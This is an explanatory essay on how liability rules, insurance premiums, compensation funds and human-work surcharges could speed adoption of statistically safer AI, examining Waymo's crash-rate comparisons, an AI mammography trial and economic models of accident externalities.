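# Using liability and insurance to push adoption of AI that is statistically safer

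## How could liability and insurance push people towards safer AI?

Liability law determines who must pay when one person's activity injures another, and insurance spreads that payment over everyone who buys a policy. Together they put a price on dangerous work. In some kinds of work, an AI system is statistically safer than the people who do it, meaning it causes less expected harm for the same amount of work, such as a mile driven or a scan read. Lawmakers and insurers could make using people for this work more expensive relative to using AI, so that the safer AI is adopted sooner.

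A safer service can be available and still not spread. A commuter who could take a driverless taxi may already own a car and like driving it. A clinic that could have software read its scans already has radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) and a routine that suits them. Its lawyer also knows how a claim over a tumour missed by a doctor would go, but can only guess how a claim over one missed by software would. The commuter and the clinic are both responding sensibly to the consequences they face themselves, but some of the harm falls on other people.

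Driving and medical diagnosis are the leading cases because the safety evidence and the law are furthest along there. Researchers can compare the safety record of Waymo's driverless taxis with that of human drivers per mile, and later tests often reveal whether someone read a scan correctly. But a cyclist hit by a car is usually a stranger to the driver and agreed to nothing, whereas a patient with a missed tumour came to the doctor for help.

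### One crash and one missed tumour

A driver might glance at a phone, run a red light and break a cyclist's leg. A radiologist might overlook a small tumour on a chest scan that another doctor finds a year later, after it has spread.

In most American states the cyclist would sue the driver for negligence. The Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, defines negligence as the failure to use the care that reasonably prudent people would use in like circumstances. The driver with the phone clearly fails that test. If the same driver had been watching the road and slid on ice that nobody could have seen, the cyclist would have no claim for the same broken leg. A court would compare the radiologist's reading with what a competent radiologist would have seen, a benchmark that lawyers call the standard of care.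 If most careful radiologists would also have missed the tumour, the patient would probably get nothing.

Under strict liability, the cyclist would have to show only that the driving caused the injury, however careful the driver had been. The driver on the ice would have to pay, just as the driver with the phone would.

If software does both jobs, there is no driver to accuse, so the cyclist turns to the company that made the car, and the patient to the company that made the diagnostic program. Product liability covers harm from a defective product. In a 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, John Villasenor described what might count as a defect in a driverless car. One car might leave the factory with a flawed prototype of the braking software, and its maker would then be liable however careful it had been. Or every car of a given model might warn its driver too late to take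 over. A court would typically then ask whether another design could have reduced the risk without spoiling the car or adding too much to its cost. Such design claims are close to negligence claims, because they depend heavily on which risks the maker could have foreseen. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn buyers of a danger.

European law depends less on what the maker could have foreseen. Under the EU's new rules, software counts as a product, and an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). AI providers will then be in the same legal position as makers of physical goods, in the view of Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog. Taylor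 Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, a law firm's note, uses a medical app as its example. A missed tumour does not by itself prove a defect. If a program finds 95 tumours in 100 where doctors find 90, it still misses five, and those five patients would have to show that the program should have performed better.

The driver and the radiologist usually don't pay the whole bill themselves, because each has liability insurance. The insurer pays claims and charges a premium to cover the claims it expects. A risk-based premium depends on the policyholder's own expected losses, so a driver with three crashes pays more than a driver with none. Britain has adapted this for cars that drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim directly, so an injured cyclist need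 not find out whether a person or a program was to blame. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that the insurer can then try to recover the money from the car's maker.

No-fault compensation pays injured people without deciding who was to blame. The cyclist sends a claim form and medical records to a fund, shows that the crash caused the injury and receives a payment, often after giving up the right to sue. The United States already has a program like this for people injured by childhood vaccines. The tumour case would be harder, because someone would still have to judge how much of the patient's illness came from the year's delay and how much from the disease.

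### Three levers on one price

Lawmakers who want safer AI to spread can make human work more expensive, charge AI makers less, or move injury claims from the courts to a compensation fund. Each option affects adoption by changing what buyers pay.

Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, imagined two cars that cost the same to build, one of which drives itself. Claims from the ordinary car's crashes usually go to the driver and the driver's insurer, while more of the claims from the automated car's crashes go to its maker, which adds their cost to the car's price. If victims recover more of their losses from makers than from drivers, the automated car can look more expensive even though it is safer.

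Suppose a person's driving causes $1,000 of harm in an average year. The driver's premium covers $400, and victims, their health insurers and taxpayers bear the other $600. That $600 is an external cost, meaning expected harm from an activity that falls on others and that the person doing it does not pay for. An automated car covering the same miles would cause $400 of harm, and its maker would pay for all of it and pass the cost on to the buyer. The buyer would pay $400 either way and so has no financial reason to switch, although switching would prevent $600 of harm a year.

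The simplest remedy is to raise the driver's $400. A legislature could require drivers to carry more insurance, which would raise their premiums. Smith (2016), in *How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving*, urged policymakers to promote automation partly by expecting more of today's drivers and vehicles. Courts could also judge people against what the safer AI would have done, as the law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed, which would make human mistakes cost more to insure. In a clinic, malpractice premiums would rise for scans that doctors read unaided, and the fee for each of those scans would then rise too. Insurers can also tie premiums more closely to how each person drives. Dewees, in *Automated Vehicle Safety Still Depends on the Driver*, suggests basing rates on recorded driving, including whether the driver has switched on the car's automated safety features.

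Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, proposed a version that treats human and automated driving alike. Every carmaker would pay for the losses from every crash of its cars, whoever or whatever was driving, and a victim would have to prove only that the harm arose from the use of the car. Carmakers would build the expected losses into their prices. In the invented case, this would add $1,000 a year to the cost of the ordinary car and $400 to that of the automated one, without any subsidy. The real gap would be smaller, because Logue would probably leave out pain and suffering. Logue also acknowledges that older cars would become relatively cheap if they stayed outside the scheme, and people drive most older cars themselves.

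Lawmakers might also promote safer AI by reducing what its makers pay for harm, for example by capping damages or barring certain lawsuits. Makers would expect to pay less, and competition should lead them to pass some of the saving on to buyers. If the maker's bill drops from $400 to $100, the automated car gains a $300 advantage, but it still causes $400 of harm, and the people it injures bear the other $300. Villasenor thought such broad protection unnecessary, arguing that existing product law gives makers a strong reason to be careful and copes well with new technology. Anderson, Brown and Safford, in *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles*, worry more that keeping rules that assume a human driver is at fault could mean missing a chance to promote safer vehicles. In the EU, a Green lawmaker defended liability rules specific to AI by saying, "If a phone charger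 explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers had split over bringing such rules back.

A compensation fund mainly reduces companies' uncertainty about what they will owe. Smith distinguishes a company's liability exposure, the claims it will pay, from its liability uncertainty, its inability to predict those claims. A maker that expects $400 of claims per car but fears $900 may charge buyers $600 to cover them, or keep the car off the market. Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, similarly expect insurers to refuse to write policies they cannot price. They propose a federal fund that would replace this uncertain cost with a known charge, to which each participating maker might contribute according to the miles its automated vehicles drive.

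Pearl, in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, would finance a compensation fund through a tax on each fully automated vehicle, shared by buyer and seller. Pearl estimates the tax at about $270 per vehicle once makers sell 7.4 million such vehicles a year. That estimate seems too low, because Pearl assumes that automation prevents 94% of crashes but then counts 3% as remaining instead of 6%. The tax should be closer to $530, which is still small compared with the price of a car. Victims could either accept money from the fund and give up the right to sue the maker, or refuse it and go to court. The law professor Robert Rabin would entirely replace lawsuits over highly automated vehicles with a fund that makers finance, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it unwarranted to shut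 off such lawsuits and notes that automated cars may endanger some people more than others.

How a company recovers its liability costs can matter as much as the amount it recovers. Smith roughly estimated what carmakers' liability costs would be if every car drove itself and crash costs had halved. If makers recovered each year's costs from that year's buyers, each buyer would pay about $15,000 per car, because those buyers would be covering crashes across the whole fleet. A taxi service could recover the same costs by charging about eight cents a mile.

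### Paying for harm and paying a penalty

A human-work surcharge is any rule, tax or premium that raises the cost of having a person do work that AI does more safely. The term covers two quite different policies. Raising the driver's payment from $400 to $1,000 makes the driver pay for harm that driving causes, while raising it to $1,500 adds a $500 charge for not having switched to AI.

Charging drivers $1,000 would be justified even if nobody had ever built a driverless car, and the same reasoning applies to the AI maker, who would pay $400. Someone who pays in full and still prefers to drive has at least covered the expected cost to other people. The extra $500 needs a separate justification. Perhaps people overrate their own driving so badly that an accurate price won't get them to switch, or perhaps early riders help improve the technology for later ones. Those could be good reasons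 for the government to influence people's choice, but a driver can fairly reply that the government should not influence it at all. Even Villasenor, who expects automation to make roads dramatically safer, would not forcibly take away the choice to drive.

It is harder to tell in diagnosis than in driving whether someone caused harm or only failed to prevent it. The driver creates the danger to the cyclist, whereas the radiologist did not give the patient a tumour. For the radiologist, the answer depends on whether the reading is compared with no scan, a careful colleague's reading, or the software's. A careful doctor's miss looks like harm the doctor caused only when compared with the software's reading, and choosing that comparison assumes much of what supporters of a surcharge want to prove.

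### A hundred deaths or forty

Suppose that some kind of human work kills 100 people a year, and that 40 would die if AI did all of it. Thirty of those 40 would also have died if people had done the work. They might be pedestrians who step out too late for any driver to stop, or patients whose tumours neither a doctor nor the software could detect. The other 10 would have lived, but die because the software makes an error that a person would easily have avoided. Switching to AI therefore saves 70 people and kills 10 others, for a net gain of 60 lives a year.

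The fall from 100 deaths to 40 could involve anywhere from zero to 40 new victims, depending on how many of the 40 would have died anyway. If all 40 are new victims, the change saves 100 people and kills 40 others, and the net gain is still 60. This is a risk shift, a change in who comes to harm and how, which can happen even while total harm falls. The philosopher Patrick Lin described one in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), where driverless cars halve 32,000 annual road deaths by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Lin then considered a more extreme case, with 32,000 people saved and 31,000 new victims. That is still a gain of 1,000 lives, but few people would accept it quickly.

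In the example, each year of delay means 60 more deaths on balance, though it spares 10 people who would have died under the new arrangement. Whether to speed the change is a separate question from what anyone owes those 10, and a good answer to one may not be a good answer to the other. Protecting makers from lawsuits might bring the change forward while leaving the 10 families with less. Charging human drivers more might also bring it forward, but would do nothing for those families unless someone set the money aside for them. It also won't always be possible to tell which 10 of the 40 people killed under the new arrangement would otherwise have lived. A court or a fund would have to work out what a human driver or doctor would have done in each case, or treat all 40 alike.

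## How is it shown that AI is safer than people?

The drop from 100 deaths to 40 was a hypothetical example, but driverless taxis have real crash counts. The case that they are safer rests on comparing how often they crash per mile with how often human drivers do. Both rates are easy to get wrong. A government that wants drivers to pay more because software drives better needs a difference too large to be explained by counting errors.

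### What has to match

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to count the same kind of harm on both sides and add back the human crashes that never reached police records. Suppose a taxi company reports 50 crashes over ten million driverless miles, and police records show 40 for human drivers over the same distance. The software might look worse only because the company had to report every scraped bumper to regulators, while most people who scrape a bumper tell nobody. Even when a crash injures someone, American drivers fail to report it about a third of the time, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

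The human and AI crash rates must also count the same thing. Waymo, which publishes its crash record online, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts the fleet's crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the number of crashes in police statistics makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

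Dense city streets produce more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so a self-driving city taxi has to be compared with human drivers on the same streets. Software that reads scans has to be compared with doctors reading scans from similar patients, since software that reads only easy cases will miss few tumours.

The choice of which people to compare the AI with is more contentious. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo uses that average deliberately, to measure its cars' effect on the roads as they are now, but a sober, careful driver facing a surcharge could fairly object to it. Waymo also tests its software in simulations against an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, but nobody can work out the real crash rate of such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The same problem arises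 in diagnosis, where a hospital could compare software with an average radiologist, a specialist, or two doctors reading each scan independently.

The human average is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if software replaced a cross-section of its driving, but it doesn't establish that a particular person is more dangerous than the software.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

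By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the latest figures the company announced that September.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
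| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over that distance, average human drivers would have had roughly 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 183. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, one vehicle rear-ended another, and judging by IIHS data, Waymo's car was usually in front. A person would have to be five to six times safer than the average driver to match Waymo's overall injury crash rate.

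The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. The study builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. According to Waymo's published account of the method, the benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles, and includes only passenger vehicles. It also raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

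Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into eleven types, and the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction has held up in the 2026 data, in which Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark.

Waymo would keep most of its advantage without the correction for unreported crashes. The human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

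Weighting by location has a larger effect, at least in San Francisco. Waymo estimates the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, reports a San Francisco rate of 1.27. It uses police reports without adding unreported crashes, and it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Adding unreported crashes would raise its figure to about 1.9, and most of the remaining gap presumably comes from location. City streets may well be several times as dangerous as the region around them, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on a model of how much more dangerous they are. Using the IIHS figures, the reduction there is 76%.

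### What outsiders found

People don't report every crash to the police. Teoh and colleagues accounted for this by counting only the automated-vehicle crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported, rather than by estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and 22% qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving themselves, over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas and years, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

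The researchers acknowledge that reading company-written descriptions, some of them partly blacked out, is subjective. But the result would hold even if they had misjudged many crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they judged too minor.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely by city. In Phoenix, Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers, but in San Francisco it had only 35% fewer. It had slightly more in Austin, where it had driven barely half a million miles and crashed twice. The institute's president described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and called the federal data system inadequate to track a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less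 often than people is not enough by itself to make a driverless service safe.

Insurance claims are another check, and they bear more directly on liability. A third-party claim is a demand for money by someone other than the policyholder, so counting only these claims leaves out many crashes that were plainly not the policyholder's fault. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers from similar postcodes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety features, so its advantage isn't merely due to having newer cars. But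 some owners of new cars drive drunk, so this comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver.

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an American trade group, wants more evidence before its members treat automated miles differently from human ones. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on how often losses happen, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. The request is reasonable because a car covered in expensive sensors could crash less often but cost more to repair each time, and a crash rate alone would not show the higher repair cost.

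Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, was more positive in a comment that Waymo (2026) published in June. Flannagan thought the similar results across cities supported the conclusions, and that Waymo had taken the differences between the human and driverless data seriously in its methods.

Statistical adjustment cannot fix the problem that driverless taxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with no occupants. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is aboard, fell by about as much. This is a good reply, but only for injuries per mile.

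Crash rates per mile can overstate the safety gain per trip, because Waymo's cars also drive without passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now have no passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, each mile of passenger travel would take two miles of driving, and the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 64% for someone who gave up driving their own car. The IIHS figure for reportable crashes would shrink from 68% to 36%. Waymo is still safer by these rough estimates, but a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train adds some road risk.

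### Too few deaths to count

Deaths are the hardest harm to compare because human drivers cause so few per mile. The American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). This benchmark also changes over time, and it rose by 23% during the pandemic as some people began speeding, driving impaired and not wearing seat belts on emptier roads.

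Suppose a driverless fleet has covered *n* miles without a death. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of such a record is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate, the highest rate still plausible given the record, is about 3/*n*. To bring the bound down to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

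A fleet exactly twice as safe as people would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death. Most fleets that safe would therefore fail this test and need more miles to show that they are safer than people.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles look close to the distance needed, but its record is not free of deaths. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault has to include that death, even though another car hit him first. Waymo's published comparison leaves out the crash because it doesn't cover Dallas and its data end in June.

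The target of 275 million miles also uses a slightly wrong benchmark. It is based on the national rate, which counts people killed on all roads, whereas Waymo should be compared with how often a human-driven car is in a fatal crash on the kinds of streets Waymo uses. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such cases in about 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. They found none for Waymo up to the end of 2024, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about one over the same 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

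An average human driver would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish its own number, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and instead groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes in that combined group, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. If at most one of the three was fatal, that would be strong evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes, because an average human driver would have so few only about 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be only suggestive, because an average human driver would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

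Waymo has tried to get around the shortage by reconstructing real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replacing the human drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only software would cause, because they were all based on crashes that human drivers had.

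Waymo's cars probably have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, given how far serious injuries have fallen. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the percentage reduction in deaths, and the 95% in Waymo's announcement refers to something else.

### Other driverless systems

None of this evidence applies to AI driving in general. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies must report their crashes but don't have to publish their driverless mileage, and they don't. Without the mileage, there is no way to tell whether a given number of crashes is high or low.

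Tesla's evidence is even weaker. For years the company has published the distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software. Drivers were supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and they may well choose easier roads. IIHS warns that supervised systems like this, which many carmakers now sell, bring their own risks, because watching a machine drive is monotonous and many people trust it too much. A good record for such cars would not show that the software could drive safely alone. It would also be wrong to treat a bad record as evidence against Waymo.

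Companies that do have driverless mileage have had different crash rates. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used California's records to compare driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, arguably a better benchmark for a taxi than the whole population. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped running driverless cars, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. Both companies had driven about a million miles or less, so the comparison was preliminary.

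*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among all driverless operators with the mix among human drivers. This could reveal, for instance, that an unusual share of one company's crashes happen while turning. But a company's cars could have an ordinary mix of crash types and still crash ten times as often as human drivers.

Autoware, an open-source driving system that anyone can download, did far worse than human drivers when tested. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average person. A law that rewarded all automated driving would reward Autoware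 as well as Waymo.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Nobody has randomly assigned a city's trips to human drivers and software, but medical researchers can run this kind of trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned women to have their scans read either in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with the help of AI. Because the groups were large and random, they should have been alike in age, health and everything else that matters, including factors nobody measured. Waymo has to adjust its benchmark to try to make human and software driving comparable.

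Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. In earlier results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

At least one radiologist still read every scan in the trial. The software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at. So the trial compared two radiologists with a combination of software and one or two radiologists, and the combination did better. It doesn't show how the software would have performed alone, because no woman in the trial was screened that way. The radiologists may have caught tumours that the software had scored as low risk, or dismissed false alarms that it had raised. The trial is excellent evidence for a hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists this kind of help, but it hardly supports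 a rule that penalises a hospital for using radiologists at all.

Finding more cancers is good if it leads to earlier treatment of dangerous ones, but screening also finds some that would never have troubled the patient. A better test is how many cancers are diagnosed between screenings, since many of these are fast-growing or were missed by the radiologists. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support is at least as safe as the usual method, but weaker evidence that it prevents serious illness.

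### Behind the average

Suppose 1,000 patients have tumours, and 100 of them have some feature that the software handles badly, perhaps an unusual kind of tissue. Doctors find 90% of the tumours in both groups. The software finds 95% among the 900 and 60% among the 100, or 91.5% overall. It is statistically safer than the doctors, but it misses 40 tumours in the smaller group where they would miss 10. A rule that pushed every patient towards the software would harm that smaller group, while the published average would show only the overall improvement.

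Showing that AI is safer for a particular group or in a particular city takes far more data than showing it is safer on average. In the IIHS study, Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but with so few cases the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's larger dataset now shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65. Waymo also had a poor result in Austin, but after 21 million miles there it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. More driving eased both concerns, but the early data could not have shown whether either problem was real.

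Waymo's figures include almost no driving in snow, because its five areas hardly get any. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, where snow is common. The published rates also exclude freeways. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, but 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's. If that means Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is a little unfair to Waymo.

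A company can also change the software in its whole fleet in a short time, whereas a human driver changes little from month to month. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because each has too few crashes to analyze separately. The combined record has been steady so far. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction in airbag crashes over 44 million miles to the end of 2024, and the figure is now 82%, after many updates and a sixfold increase in driving. That is a reason to trust the company's testing, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of the next version or of the new Hyundai model that Waymo has begun to test.

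How quickly a bad software update would show up in the crash record depends on how common the type of crash is. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes in that time, so a doubling would be clear within a month or two. Crashes with serious injury or death happen only about once in 90 million miles, or roughly twice a year. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo might have four or five in a year, which could easily happen by chance. Any law that ties a benefit to the safety record will have to settle how much of the old version's record counts toward the new one.

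## Do people already pay for the harm their work causes?

Drivers and clinics pay for some of the harm their work causes, but rarely for all of it. The economic case for a human-work surcharge depends on the harm they don't pay for. If the price of the work doesn't include that harm, buyers have no financial reason to avoid it, even when they could do so cheaply by switching to AI.

### When a switch is worth making

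Suppose an automated car costs *p* dollars a year more than an ordinary car for the same travel. Human driving causes expected harm of *H* dollars a year, and the AI causes a smaller amount, *A*. The buyer pays for only part of each, *h* of the human harm and *a* of the AI's, through premiums, the price of the car and any losses the buyer suffers in person. The buyer gains by switching when

*p* < *h* − *a*

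but the switch is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

*p* < *H* − *A*

The driver pays for $400 of the $1,000 in harm they cause each year, and the buyer of the automated car pays for all $400 of its harm, so *h* − *a* is zero while *H* − *A* is $600. If the automated car costs $250 more a year, the buyer will turn it down to save that money, and other people will go on bearing $600 of harm a year.

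A charge equal to the expected harm minus the part the driver already bears, *H* − *h*, corrects this. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax. Here it is $600, which raises the driver's bill to $1,000, so the buyer now gains by switching at any extra price below $600. The AI needs a matching charge of *A* − *a*, which is zero here only because the buyer already pays for all of the AI's harm. Someone who values driving at $700 a year would still pay the charge and drive, which on this reasoning is the right outcome.

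The charge for harm should depend on the amount of work, such as miles driven, because a flat yearly fee affects only whether someone keeps a car. Over 10,000 miles, the driver causes ten cents of harm a mile and the AI causes four. A commuter who already owns a car has paid the premium, and driving to work tomorrow adds almost nothing to it, but a driverless taxi's fare would include the AI's four cents. The charge therefore raises the taxi's price by about four cents a mile relative to driving, although the taxi causes six cents less harm a mile.

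The same comparison works in diagnosis, whether a missed tumour counts as harm caused or harm not prevented. Suppose reading errors cost patients an expected $50 a scan when a doctor works unaided and $35 when software helps. Patients gain $15 a scan either way. If the clinic's malpractice costs fall by only $3 a scan, it will refuse software that costs $10 a scan. The description does matter for the size of the total charge, because a clinic that had to pay $50 for every scan might stop offering scans that do far more good than harm.

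### What drivers leave unpaid

A driver can't pay for more harm than their insurance and savings will cover, so an uninsured driver with no savings pays nothing. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) values preventing one incapacitating injury at $1,254,700, counting lost quality of life as well as money. A driver with $10,000 in savings and a policy that pays up to $30,000 per injured person can cover at most about 3% of that harm, and the premium reflects only the $30,000 the insurer might pay.

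Buying so little cover can be sensible for the driver. The economist William Vickrey (1968) pointed out in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* that someone who could go bankrupt after a large claim has little reason to buy insurance for claims above the amount that would bankrupt them. The unpaid victim has no say in how much insurance the driver buys. Even a wealthy, well-insured driver doesn't pay for all the harm they cause, because the negligence standard requires no payment for a crash that reasonable care would not have prevented.

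Crashes in the United States cost $339.8 billion in 2019, according to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a federal study by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). That total includes medical care, lost work, damaged vehicles and traffic delays. Private insurers paid about 54% of it, crash victims 23% and taxpayers 9%. Third parties, such as charities and motorists delayed by crashes, bore the remaining 14%. Some of the insurers' share presumably came from health policies, whose premiums don't depend on how people drive.

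Those are only the money losses. When Blincoe and colleagues add the value of lost life and health, the total rises to $1.37 trillion. So three quarters of the harm is lost life and health, which no repair shop or hospital bills for, and the people hurt bear much of it.

Vickrey cites a study of people injured on Michigan's roads in 1958, who lost $178.2 million and expected to recover a little over half. They had already received $85.2 million, of which $21 million came from sources unconnected with motoring, such as medical insurance and employers' sick pay.

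### Two cars in one crash

Even if every driver had unlimited insurance and every victim were fully compensated, drivers would still pay too little, because most crashes involve two vehicles. Suppose one driver runs a red light and hits another who has a green, and each car suffers $10,000 of damage. If either driver had taken the subway, the whole $20,000 loss would have been avoided, so each decision to drive cost $20,000. But a court can only divide the $20,000 between the two drivers, so they pay an average of $10,000 each.

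Vickrey concluded that each party to a crash should pay its full cost, whoever was at fault, with no deduction for the party's own injuries. Vickrey meant the charge as a price for being on the road, which people could consider when choosing between a car, a train and a home closer to work. As a punishment, it would seem unjust to a driver who had the green light. Vickrey treated compensation for victims as a separate question, so the amount they received need not match the amount charged.

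Vickrey also saw limits to the argument. A reckless driver who misses one car may hit the next, in which case removing the first car prevents nothing. Heavy traffic can also make people more careful, and fatal accidents are unlikely in a jam. Still, accident rates on California freeways in the early 1960s were higher where traffic was heavier. Four-lane stretches with lighter traffic had 1.18 accidents per million vehicle miles, and busier ones had 1.45. This difference implies that the additional traffic brought 1.98 accidents per million vehicle miles.

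Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, looked for the same effect in insurance costs across all fifty states from 1987 to 1995. Their simplest model is

*r* = *c*₁ + *c*₂*D*

where *r* is the yearly accident cost per vehicle and *D* is traffic density, the miles that all vehicles drive in a year divided by the miles of traffic lane. The first term covers crashes that a car can have alone, and the second covers those that need another car nearby. One more driver raises the density only minutely, but that raises the cost for every other driver in the state. Added up, the cost to others comes to roughly *c*₂*D* per vehicle.

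States with heavy traffic also differ from other states in many other ways, so the researchers compared each state with itself over time. They removed trends common to all states and allowed for weather, hospital prices, alcohol consumption and the share of young men. Errors in the official mileage figures could have hidden part of the effect, so they also used the numbers of registered vehicles and licensed drivers to predict traffic density. This correction roughly tripled their estimate of *c*₂, from 0.00058 to 0.0019.

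California had a traffic density of about 729,000, so an additional vehicle cost other people nearly $1,400 a year. That is $1,725 per licensed driver, because the state had more vehicles than drivers. A version of the model that let risk rise faster with density and measured costs per mile gave $3,239. California's average insurance premium at the time was $744. In North Dakota, where roads are much emptier, the estimates ranged from −$46 to $110.

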